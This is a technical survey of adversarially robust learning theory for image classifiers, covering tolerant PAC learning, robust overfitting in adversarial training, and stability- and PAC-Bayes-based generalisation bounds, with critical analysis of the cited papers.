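For images with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.1, the comparison uses a radius of 8.8/255. Few users would care about the difference, but the larger radius rules out the isolated weak points that the hardest examples depend on.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a learner for the realisable case that calls robust ERM only once. The learner runs robust ERM against the stronger adversary to get a hypothesis h, then gives each input z the label that h assigns to most of the ball of radius γε around z. In the hard class, because a single point has no volume, this smoothing removes every weak point and leaves the classifier that outputs + everywhere.

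Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at a point z within ε of x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the large ball of radius (1 + γ)ε around x. In D dimensions, h is therefore wrong on at least a fraction ½(γ/(1+γ))^D of the large ball. By VC theory, for every x there is a finite set of points that includes at least one point from any error region this large. Controlling h's errors on these points is therefore enough, so the bound of order d log k for perturbation sets of k points applies.

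However, k grows exponentially with D, so the sample size contains a term of order d·D ln(1 + 1/γ)/α. With D = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the factor D ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400. The 2026 votes remove this factor and need no tolerance, but they require at least on the order of d* robust ERM calls instead of one.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper tolerant learner, even when the perturbation sets are Euclidean balls, so the smoothing step or something like it is necessary. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) gives a condition under which robust ERM alone suffices. The learner trains against the full set of perturbations but is tested against a smaller one. The condition is that whenever a perturbation in the smaller set makes a hypothesis err, a small ball of perturbations in the full set does too.

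### A family of distributions where robustness costs more

The 2026 theorems seem to conflict with the title of a well-known paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which studies the two spherical Gaussian distributions from the previous section. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x has mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ has Euclidean length √D, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ can be as large as a small constant times D^(1/4).

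One example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning. It gives a linear classifier with weights w = yx. On a new example, the signal contributes about D to the classifier's margin. The noise is independent across coordinates, so it contributes only about σ²√D, which is a small fraction of D. The error rate is therefore at most 1% with high probability.

A max-norm adversary lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. When σ is large, most of w is noise and ‖w‖₁ is of order σD, so the adversary can cancel the signal once ε is above order 1/σ, which is D^(−1/4). Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in each coordinate to σ/√n. For a small constant ε, this makes the classifier robust once n is of order ε²σ², which is ε²√D.

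Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better. They draw θ at random. After n examples, the best prediction for a new positive example is a Gaussian centred on some vector m, and for a new negative example the same Gaussian centred on −m. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε, the adversary can shift positives by −m and negatives by +m. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With high probability, m is this small when n is below order ε²√D/log D.

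The adversary's two shifts depend on the training sample but not on the classifier, so every classifier faces the same perturbed distribution. The extra data that robust learning needs here is therefore unrelated to the dependence of P_h on h.

The two Gaussian sample sizes are also consistent with the 2026 theorems. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the sample sizes that are enough on every distribution, and these can be equal even when the sample sizes needed on a particular distribution differ. Both Gaussian sample sizes lie within the general bound for halfspaces, as the previous section noted.

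The amount of extra data that robustness requires also depends on the form of the inputs. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust. But replacing each coordinate with its sign undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this first can learn robustly from one example.

Their experiments show a similar contrast. On MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. The same approach made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack.

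## How the perturbed distribution changes during adversarial training

Adversarial training updates the network in many small steps, and each step changes the perturbed distribution. Let h_t be the network after t epochs (passes through the training set), and let P_t be the distribution of the examples that the attack produces against h_t. Like every perturbed distribution, P_t is within W∞ distance ε of P, so the distributions at any two epochs are within 2ε of each other.

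Tian and Mao (2023) propose in *On Robust Overfitting* that P_t nevertheless becomes harder to learn from as training continues, and that this contributes to robust overfitting.

### The size of robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at epochs 100 and 150. The adversarial test error fell to its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while the adversarial training error kept falling. They found the same pattern on other data under max-norm attacks.

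| Data | ε | Lowest adversarial test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Choosing the best epoch on the test set makes the lowest error look slightly too low, but this cannot explain the rise in error on CIFAR-10. By the finite-class bound, 10,000 test images measure the error at all 200 epochs simultaneously to within 2.3 points, with 99% confidence.

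The simplest remedy is to use the network from the best epoch. With this change alone, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a leading method at the time. Of the several kinds of regularisation and data augmentation that Rice and colleagues tried, only augmentation with unlabelled data sometimes did better than stopping early.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) report in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 still fell from 47.8% at the best epoch to 42.5% at the last. Accuracy fell less with larger training radii, by 4.6 points at 12/255 and 3.2 points at 16/255.

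Some training methods largely avoid robust overfitting. In adversarial distillation, a network learns from the predicted probabilities of another robust network, its teacher. Lee and Chung tested five such methods and found an average fall of 7.2 points with one teacher but only 0.5 with another. Robey reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attack and the network optimise different objectives.

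Preventing the late rise in test error does not close the generalisation gap. With the better of the two teachers, accuracy under attack was still 28 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Tian and Mao call both the late rise and the gap "robust overfitting", and they track the gap in their experiment.

### Training new networks on the perturbed data

Tian and Mao save the network at a series of checkpoints during adversarial training. At each checkpoint they do the following:

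1. They perturb every training image and every test image against the saved network h_t.
2. They train a new network from random weights on the perturbed training images, in the ordinary way and without any further attack.
3. They measure the new network's error on the perturbed test images.

Tian and Mao call this an induced distribution experiment. The new networks for a given dataset all have the same architecture and training settings. They all reach zero training error, so each network's test error equals its generalisation gap. Tian and Mao repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

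| Data | New network's test error at an early checkpoint | At a later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% (checkpoint 80) | 23.89% (checkpoint 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19% (checkpoint 80) | 48.99% (checkpoint 120) |
| Reduced ImageNet, ten classes | 21.65% (checkpoint 20) | 38.52% (checkpoint 60) |

On all three datasets, the adversarial generalisation gap widens as the new network's error rises. On MNIST, where adversarial training generalises well, this error stays low throughout.

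Tian and Mao also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different amounts of weight decay during adversarial training. More weight decay narrowed the adversarial gap and lowered the new networks' test error, and less weight decay did the opposite.

If the attack finds the worst points, the adversarial gap of h_t is its ordinary gap between P_t and the perturbed training set. This follows from the earlier change of variables and implies nothing about a different network. The new network starts from random weights and is connected to h_t only through the perturbed images. The perturbations must therefore have some property that makes generalisation harder for other networks too.

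The new network still does much better on these images than h_t, the network they were made to fool. Tian and Mao report an adversarial test error of up to 44% on CIFAR-10, while the new network's error at checkpoint 120 is about 24%. Most of the perturbed images can therefore still be classified correctly, and another network can avoid many of h_t's errors.

### Whether the perturbed distribution itself becomes harder

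Cutting the learning rate could both widen the adversarial gap and change the perturbations, without either effect causing the other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 began whenever they cut the learning rate, was worse after a larger cut, and did not occur if they never cut it. The standard schedule makes its first cut at epoch 100, halfway between checkpoints 80 and 120. Weight decay could also affect both the gap and the perturbations, because it limits how closely the network can fit its training images.

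The early error of 3.6% is close to the error of about 4% that Tian and Mao give for ordinary training on clean images, which suggests that the perturbations at checkpoint 80 do not harm a new network. But the attack uses the true label of every image, including the test images, so the perturbation can reveal the label, which may lower the error.

For example, suppose an attacked linear classifier has weights (1, 0.01) and the second coordinate of every clean input is zero. Under a max-norm limit of ε, the worst perturbation moves that coordinate to −yε. A new classifier can then predict the label from that coordinate without error, even if the clean inputs contain no information about the label. A low error on P_t therefore doesn't show that the clean images are easy to classify. But losing the label information in the perturbations could not by itself raise the error to 24%, because the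 error on clean images is only about 4%.

The most serious problem is that Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training set, like the perturbed test set, as an independent sample from P_t. This is right for the test set, which was not used to train h_t. But h_t was fitted to the training images, so their perturbed versions are no longer independent, as the clean images were. An overfitted network resists nearly every attack on its training images but fails on many test images, so the attack may well change the two sets differently.

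In the linear example, suppose a more flexible network has fitted its training examples so closely that the attack moves their second coordinate to +yε but moves it to −yε on new examples. A classifier trained on the perturbed training set could learn to read the label from this coordinate and then get every perturbed test example wrong. A classifier trained on actual draws from P_t would make no mistakes, so the measured error would come entirely from the mismatch between the two sets, not from any difficulty in learning P_t.

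Real networks are unlikely to behave this neatly, but there is some evidence for a mismatch. Wang and colleagues examined test images that an attack had pushed into a wrong class. After the learning-rate cut, these images contained fewer and fewer of the features that normally indicate that class. By that measure, the perturbed test images became less misleading just when Tian and Mao's new networks began to make more errors on them.

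A different split of the data would separate the two explanations. One could run adversarial training on half of the training images, then perturb the other half and the test set against the resulting network. Both perturbed sets would be independent draws from P_t. If a new network trained on the perturbed half still did much worse at later checkpoints, that would show that P_t does become harder to learn. Tian and Mao do not report such a test.

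Tian and Mao presented the experiment as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. The later studies discussed below test other explanations and do not repeat the experiment.

### Local dispersion

To explain why P_t might become harder, Tian and Mao measure how far apart nearby inputs land after the attack. Let A_t(z) be the point at which the attack on h_t ends when it starts from z, always staying within ε of x. The local dispersion at an example (x, y) is

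Disp_t(x, y) = E ‖A_t(x + ρ) − A_t(x + ρ′)‖²,

where ρ and ρ′ are independent random perturbations, uniform over the max-norm ball of radius ε, and the norm is Euclidean.

For a linear classifier with no zero weights, the dispersion is zero under the usual CIFAR-10 attack. The attack's ten steps of 2/255 can cross the whole ball, which is 16/255 wide, so every starting point ends at the same corner. The dispersion is largest when each coordinate ends at either extreme with equal probability, which gives 2Dε², or about 6 for CIFAR-10 images.

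The idea is that if a training image and a test image are close together and the attack sends them to nearly the same place, a network that is right on one will probably be right on the other. To make this precise, Tian and Mao assume that every real input is a hidden "anchor" plus uniform noise of size up to ε, and that the true label never changes within ε of an anchor. Their Theorem 5.1 then considers a single loss function f that is L-Lipschitz in the input and never exceeds M in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent draws from P_t, the generalisation gap of f is at most

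(2L/√n) √(E Disp_t) + 2Lε√D/√n + (2M/√n) ( √(ln(1/δ)/2) + 1 ),

where the expectation is over the anchors.

The proof first bounds how far the gap can deviate from its expected value, which gives most of the last term. It then compares two independent samples and separates the effects of the noise and the anchors. Redrawing the noise around an anchor changes the loss by at most L times the distance between the two endpoints of the attack, which is why the bound depends on the dispersion.

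For a fixed function, however, the dispersion is unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by M√(ln(2/δ)/2n) for any distribution, provided losses lie between 0 and M. This bound is always smaller than even the last term of the theorem's bound. With n = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and L = M = 1, Hoeffding's bound is 0.007, while the theorem's is 0.038 when the dispersion is zero and 0.060 when it is at its maximum.

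The new network at checkpoint 120 had a gap of 0.24. The gap is this large because the network was chosen to fit the training set, and a bound for one fixed function does not cover that choice. Tian and Mao leave bounds for restricted classes of functions to future work. The zero-one loss they measure is also not Lipschitz, because it jumps at the decision boundary.

The theorem therefore does not explain the experiment, but dispersion might still matter for reasons the theorem does not cover. The intuition about nearby images seldom applies, because two different photographs rarely differ by at most 2ε in every pixel.

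Tian and Mao measured dispersion by running the attack from 250 pairs of random starting points around each test image. Dispersion rose during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, as did the new networks' test error, but dispersion fell on MNIST.

The average distance between the perturbed images and the clean ones shrank at the same time, so the perturbations became smaller but more scattered. This is possible because dispersion depends on how much the perturbations differ from each other, not on how long they are. In two dimensions, suppose every starting point at first leads to the perturbation (ε, ε), so the length is 1.41ε and the dispersion is zero. If half of the starting points later lead to (0.9ε, 0) and the other half to (0, 0.9ε), the length falls to 0.9ε but the dispersion rises to 0.81ε².

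Tian and Mao conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorises its perturbed training images, so that attacks from nearby starting points go in different directions. If they are right, the change in P_t is one effect of memorisation. The angles between perturbations also widened on MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, so a wider spread of directions is not enough to cause robust overfitting.

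### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested the role of the perturbations by removing some of them. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and intervened at epoch 100, before robust overfitting began. When they removed the perturbations from all examples with an adversarial loss below 1.5 but kept the clean images, robust overfitting remained severe. Robust overfitting was much milder in a separate run where they removed those images altogether.

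Yu and colleagues conclude that the overfitting comes from the clean data. Their experiment shows that the network can overfit even when the examples it already fits well are left unperturbed. The remaining examples were still perturbed, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for P_t. Their explanation is that the network improves much more on the training set than on new data, so features that withstand attack on the training images may not do so on test images. This difference could also produce the mismatch in Tian and Mao's experiment.

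Wang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to memorisation after the learning-rate cut. Smaller updates let the network fit perturbed training images that it previously got wrong, including fragile features that the attack added. The attack can then fool the network more easily on test images by using those features. They tested whether, for example, a network that used to misclassify perturbed training images of cats as dogs would misclassify more perturbed test images of dogs as cats after the cut. The correlation between the two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

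Lee and Chung attribute the overfitting to particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using six methods, and every network, even at its best epoch, failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They then built training sets in which up to 20% of the images came from this group. Overfitting under plain adversarial training worsened as the proportion of these images increased.

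This is stronger evidence than a correlation along one training run, because Lee and Chung changed the training data directly. They also prove a matching result for a two-layer network that cannot represent the useful feature of some training examples. The network's adversarial test error goes to zero when the training set has no such examples, but with a few of them it memorises noise instead, and its error is at least about one half. But in this model the training attack can change only the part of the input that contains the useful feature, while the test attack can also exploit the memorised noise. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the same failure would occur if the network trained against the full attack.

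Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, also find that hard examples make overfitting worse and that giving them less weight helps. Yu and colleagues reduced overfitting by removing examples with a low loss. The two findings seem contradictory but may be compatible, since a hard example has a low loss once the network has memorised it.

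Wei and colleagues argue that, late in training, a network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because these features also raise the scores of wrong classes. Their measure of how much the network relies on such features fell from 25.6 at the best epoch to 9.0 at the last, but this evidence is again correlational. Their supporting theorem compares the solutions for different values of ε in a simple linear model, so it does not show that a network first learns the shared features and later stops using them.

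PGD usually keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction of a step. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, replace the sign with a smooth function and find smaller generalisation gaps. They explain this through expansiveness, which measures how far a perturbation can move when the weights change. However, the smooth attack is also weaker, and networks trained with it may not withstand the usual attack even on their training images. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the network having an easier task.

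## Bounds based on the stability of the training algorithm

Uniform convergence covers even hypotheses that training would never produce. Stability analysis studies the training algorithm instead of the hypothesis class H. If replacing one training example barely changes the trained network's loss, the network's average generalisation gap is small. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that this argument can work where uniform convergence fails. The leave-one-out analysis of bagging used a similar idea.

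Write A(S) for the network that algorithm A produces from the sample S. The algorithm is ρ-uniformly stable if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any test example (x, y),

E [ loss of A(S) on (x, y) − loss of A(S′) on (x, y) ] ≤ ρ,

where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. A lemma by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) states that the expected generalisation gap is then at most ρ.

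To prove it, draw a fresh example z and let Sᵢ be the sample with z in place of the training example zᵢ. All n + 1 examples are independent draws from P, so testing A(S) on zᵢ gives the same expected loss as testing A(Sᵢ) on z. The expected gap is therefore the average over i of

E [ loss of A(S) on z − loss of A(Sᵢ) on z ],

and each of these terms is at most ρ.

The proof does not depend on how we calculate the loss, so the lemma holds for the worst-case loss even though P_h changes with h. The difficulty is proving that adversarial training is stable.

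### Gradient steps on the worst-case loss

At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random training example and subtracts τ times the gradient of its loss from the weights. Suppose we run it on S and S′ with the same random choices, and let G be the maximum length of the gradient. Each step uses the replaced example with probability 1/n, in which case the distance between the two runs' weights grows by at most 2τG. Otherwise, both runs use the same example, and the distance doesn't grow if the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient is β-Lipschitz, and τ is at most 1/β. Under these conditions, the expected distance after N steps is at most 2τGN/n, so the expected gap is at most 2τG²N/n.

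This argument fails for the worst-case loss because its gradient is the ordinary gradient at the worst point, which can jump when the weights change slightly. Take a linear classifier with loss 1 − y⟨w, x⟩, the example x = (1, 0) with label +1, and a max-norm adversary with ε = 0.1. The adversary adds 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|) to the loss. Suppose w₁ is the same positive number in both runs, while w₂ is 0.001 in one and −0.001 in the other. With step size τ = 0.1, one step on this example changes w₂ to −0.009 in the first run and 0.009 in the second. The distance between the runs grows from 0.002 to 0.018, although both used the same example. This can happen at any step, so the factor of 1/n in the argument no longer helps.

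The jumps disappear if the loss is strongly concave in the input. The penalised loss of Sinha and colleagues has this property when λ is large. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) obtained a bound of the ordinary form for strongly concave losses, but the loss of a typical network isn't strongly concave.

### Approximate smoothness

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) treated adversarial training as SGD on a general non-smooth convex loss. Bassily and colleagues had already bounded the generalisation gap for such losses at order τG²(√N + N/n). Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that this bound does not contain ε, so it is just as large when the adversary can barely change the inputs.

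They replace smoothness with a weaker condition, called η-approximate smoothness:

‖gradient at w − gradient at w′‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖ + η.

The worst points for w and w′ both lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. If K is the fastest rate at which the weight gradient can change as the input moves, the worst-case loss satisfies the condition with η = 2Kε. Each step can then move the runs apart by an extra τη, and for convex losses

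expected gap ≤ τGN (η + 2G/n).

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary bound, but for realistic ε the new term soon becomes very large. For example, training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes about 78,200 steps. With G = K = 1, τ = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the ordinary part of the bound is then 0.03 and the new term is 49. The term τG²√N that Xing and colleagues used is only 2.8, up to a constant factor. With these values, the bound that depends on ε is smaller than theirs only for about the first 250 steps.

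The new term also does not shrink as n grows, but whether adversarial training would overfit even with unlimited data depends on how N changes with n. The two runs are identical until they draw the replaced example, and with one example per step, the chance that they ever draw it is at most N/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is therefore at most N/n, whatever the attack. If N stays fixed while n grows, the gap vanishes, so the constant term comes from the proof rather than from adversarial training.

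In practice, people train for a fixed number of epochs, so N grows with n. The simple bound N/n is then useless because it equals the number of epochs, and the term τGNη grows in proportion to n.

Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound, showing that for some losses that meet their conditions, the two runs end at least of order ητ√N apart. By the same argument, this can hold only once N is comparable to n. The bound is also on the distance between weights, and networks with different weights can have similar losses.

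The upper bound gives one explanation of robust overfitting. Longer training lowers the training loss but raises the bound on the generalisation gap, so there is a best time to stop. Averaging the weights over the course of training halves the bound.

The bound does not match the timing of robust overfitting in the usual experiments. It grows with the sum of the step sizes. In the standard schedule, the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, so about 95% of the bound accumulates before the first learning-rate cut, whereas measured robust overfitting starts just after it.

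The evidence on ε is also mixed. In Xiao and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy under attack fell faster as ε rose from 2/255 to 10/255. But in Wei and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, the fall was smaller at 16/255 than at 8/255.

Later papers extended this analysis. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a bound that depends on the data distribution, and uses it to interpret how the generalisation gap changes when the training data is poisoned. Tian and Mao note that this bound also has a term that does not vanish as n grows. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) study convex losses when several connected computers train together, and again find a bound that grows with ε and the number of steps.

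### Expansiveness

The constant η = 2Kε is the same for every attack that stays within ε of the input, because its derivation uses only the size of the perturbation. Tian and Mao therefore measure how a particular attack's perturbations change with the weights. They use one map, π, to perturb inputs during training and another, J, during evaluation. The evaluation measures clean loss if J leaves inputs unchanged, worst-case loss if J is the exact transport map T_h, and the loss reported in experiments if J is a PGD attack.

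The expansiveness of J at scale c is

q_c(J) = sup ‖J(x; y, w) − J(x; y, w′)‖ / ‖w − w′‖,

where the supremum is over all examples and all pairs of weights more than c apart. Local dispersion, from the previous section, varies the attack's starting point, while expansiveness varies the network.

At c = 0, expansiveness is the Lipschitz constant of J with respect to the weights. It is finite for the penalised attack of Sinha and colleagues when λ is large, but infinite for an attack whose output changes discontinuously with the weights. For c > 0, expansiveness is always finite, because two perturbed versions of an input are at most 2ε√D apart. This distance is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, so q_c is at most 3.5/c.

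Let δ_n be the largest expected distance between the weights of two runs whose samples differ in one example. Let p_c be the probability that the runs end less than c apart, for the pair of samples on which the expected losses differ most. If the loss is G-Lipschitz in the weights and G_x-Lipschitz in the input, their Lemma 3.2 states that the algorithm is ρ-uniformly stable with

ρ = (G + G_x q_c(J)) δ_n + 2ε√D G_x p_c.

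The first term covers runs whose weights are at least c apart, where the perturbations differ by at most q_c(J) times the distance between the weights. The second term covers runs whose weights are closer than c and allows for the largest possible difference between their perturbations.

The lemma is looser than necessary for exact worst-case loss. The earlier inequality for suprema bounds the difference between two networks' worst-case losses by G‖w − w′‖, however far apart their worst points are. A jump in the worst point changes the gradient of the worst-case loss but not its value. Adversarial training is therefore uniformly stable with ρ = Gδ_n, and the expansiveness of J matters only when J is an imperfect attack.

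The expansiveness of the training attack π matters in either case, because it affects δ_n. When both runs draw the same example, changes in the weight gradient can multiply their distance by up to 1 + τ(β + K q_c(π)). Since τ is at most 1/β, this factor is at most 2 + K q_c(π)/β. Adding up the effects of all steps and applying the lemma gives Theorem 4.2, in which c′ is any scale of at least zero and c is a positive constant:

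expected gap ≤ (G + G_x q_c′(J)) · (2G/nβ) · Σ (2 + K q_c(π)/β)^t + 2ε√D G_x p_c′,

with the sum running from t = 0 to N.

If J is Lipschitz in the weights, we can set c′ = 0, which removes the last term. Tian and Mao conclude that the bound falls as 1/n for a fixed number of steps.

However, the sum grows exponentially with the number of steps, with a base of at least 2 even when there are no perturbations. With G = β = 1, both expansiveness terms at zero and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.66 after 13 steps and 1.3 after 14. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound therefore exceeds the largest possible loss after 14 steps. After the 78,200 steps of a normal CIFAR-10 run, it is over 10^23,000.

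Part of this growth comes from replacing every step size by its upper limit 1/β. If step t has size 1/(βt), the same recursion gives growth of order N^(1 + Kq/β), where q is q_c(π), but the thousandth step is then a thousand times smaller than the first. Convexity also slows the growth by lowering the base to 1 + Kq/β. If the loss is strongly convex with parameter μ, and q is below μ/(2K), the bound on δ_n is 4G/(n(μ − 2Kq)) for any number of steps. Neither convexity result applies to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

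The constant c is also a problem, because in the proof it is the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs at any step. If the replacement example is almost identical to the original, this distance can be arbitrarily small, and for an attack that jumps, q_c(π) can then be arbitrarily large. The proof does not rule this out, so it does not establish a rate of 1/n for training with such an attack.

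### The sign function in PGD

Because the usual PGD attack keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, its expansiveness has no finite limit as c goes to zero. If J is this attack, Tian and Mao can only bound the gap, for large n, by

(1 − δ_n/B) · 2ε√D G_x

plus an arbitrarily small amount, where B is an upper limit on the distance between the two runs. As training becomes more stable, δ_n goes to zero and the bound rises towards 2ε√D G_x. For CIFAR-10 with G_x = 1, that is about 3.5.

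The bound worsens as training becomes more stable, which is suspicious. This happens because the probability p_c includes the case where the two runs end with identical weights. Their perturbations are then identical too, but the lemma still bounds their difference only by 2ε√D. If we exclude this case, the remaining probability is at most N/n, so the term vanishes as n grows with N fixed. Tian and Mao acknowledge that their constant does not prove that the true gap fails to vanish.

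The experiment mentioned in the previous section replaces the sign of each gradient coordinate g with tanh(γg), which approaches the sign as γ grows. Networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs, with ε = 8/255, ten attack steps and values of γ from 1 to 100,000. The theory predicts that γ has a large effect. On CIFAR-10, where each attack step has size 2/255, and with the relevant Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the upper bound on expansiveness is about 1.1 at γ = 10. At γ = 100,000, it is the smaller of about 10²⁹ and 3.5/c.

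The generalisation gaps shrank as γ fell, though Tian and Mao show them only as curves and don't list their sizes. On CIFAR-10, test error began to rise after the first learning-rate cut when γ was 100,000, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but not when γ was 10.

A small γ weakens the attack considerably. If γg is 0.1 in some coordinate, each step changes that coordinate by only about a tenth of 2/255, so ten steps move it by about 2/255, a quarter of the allowed perturbation. Training and test error are both high under the usual sign attack, so a small gap between them is of little use. The gap could also be small because the training task is easier, rather than because expansiveness is lower. The same objection applies to the paper's suggestion that the sign function explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

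A second experiment used a family of attacks indexed by p, in which each step is the best step of a given p-norm length. The sign attack is the case p = ∞, and at p = 1 each step changes a single coordinate. Gaps tended to grow with p, and nearly all attacks with p ≥ 1.3 had gaps above 30 percentage points. The sign attack was again the strongest. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks that raise the training loss equally but differ in expansiveness.

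### Training methods designed for stability

A different training method can limit the effect of jumps without weakening the attack. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, add a second set of weights, u, as an anchor and minimise

R̂_adv(w) + (κ/2)‖w − u‖²

over both w and u. The best solutions are the same as without the anchor, since u can equal w. The method trains w for a while with u fixed, then moves u part of the way towards w.

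With u fixed and κ large enough, the objective is strongly convex in w. If the loss is convex, the objective's curvature is at least κ. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 2G/n, so the minimiser moves by at most 2G/(nκ), even if the gradient is discontinuous. The minimum value is a smooth function of u, so standard stability arguments apply to the updates of u. The analysis assumes that worst-case losses are computed exactly, but it does not require tracking how the worst-case points move.

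For non-convex networks, Xiao and colleagues obtain a bound of order N^a/n with a < 1, where N counts the updates of u. This bound no longer contains the term proportional to ε. The theorem requires the ordinary loss to be smooth, κ to exceed a constant that is hard to estimate for a network, and w to come very close to its minimiser before each update of u. In the convex case, meeting this last requirement takes on the order of n² gradient steps in total, or about 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, whereas a normal run of 200 epochs processes 10 million examples.

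In their experiments, test accuracy under attack no longer fell late in training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a large network on CIFAR-10, with and without extra data labelled by another model.

| Training loss | SGD | Anchor method | SGD, extra data | Anchor method, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 50.80% | 51.66% | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% | 59.45% | 62.76% |

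Extra data helped more than the anchor did. Weight averaging, which is the limit of the anchor method as κ goes to zero, also reached comparable accuracy, although it lacks the stability guarantee. The anchor method's gain may therefore come from averaging rather than from the stability that the theorem establishes.

*Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) analyses free adversarial training, which other researchers introduced to save computation. This method starts from a random perturbation and updates the weights and the perturbation simultaneously, several times on the same batch. The perturbation therefore depends on the weights' recent values and changes by only one attack step at a time, whereas an exact worst-case perturbation can jump across the whole perturbation set.

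The bounds of Cheng and colleagues suggest a smaller generalisation gap for free training than for ordinary adversarial training. Comparing two upper bounds can't establish which gap is smaller, but they also measured considerably smaller gaps with free training. A weak attack is a less likely explanation for the difference here, since earlier experiments found free training gave robustness comparable to that of ordinary adversarial training.

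Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024) prove in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* that early stopping controls the generalisation bound for wide enough two-layer networks with smooth activations, without assumptions about the data distribution. A smooth activation does not make the worst-case loss smooth, and they show that smoothing this loss with a Moreau envelope, the construction behind the anchor method, improves the bound further.

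### Computing stability for a particular sample

Stability bounds based on general constants are usually far too large, even without an adversary. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, find that such bounds are useless even for small networks, and compute stability instead. Their software finds a region containing all the weights that training could reach if one training example were replaced with any other, then bounds the resulting change in loss.

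Such a certificate describes only the observed sample, while the lemma concerns all samples. So they also certify what happens when several examples change, and give less weight to samples that differ more from the observed one. If the weight falls by a factor of e^(1/√n) for each changed example, about 3.9 times the largest weighted value bounds the expected gap with 95% confidence. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, on problems ranging from toy data to training the final layer of a language model.

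These results concern ordinary loss, but the theorem does not require a smooth loss, so it could also cover worst-case loss. For adversarial training, the software would have to compute a set containing every perturbation the attack could produce at any weights that training could reach. That set would be large if a small change in the weights could change the perturbation abruptly.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

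PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for a distribution over hypotheses rather than a single one. The learner fixes a prior distribution Π before seeing the sample and then learns a distribution Q. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E over h from Q of R_adv(h) ≤ E over h from Q of R̂_adv(h) + √( (KL(Q‖Π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Π) measures how much Q differs from the prior Π. The bound holds for worst-case loss because the dependence on h is inside the loss. However, computing the bound requires the exact worst-case loss of each hypothesis on the training sample.

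Viallard and colleagues avoid this by choosing perturbations that do not depend on Q. They train a set of decision trees and a prior vote on about 7,000 examples. They then attack the prior vote on 5,000 other examples and add small random noise to get up to 100 perturbed versions of each. They fix the perturbation rule before learning the final weights of the vote, so the original examples remain independent. The perturbed versions of one example are dependent, so they use a form of the theorem that allows dependent data. Their bound depends on the number of original examples, not on the number of perturbed versions.

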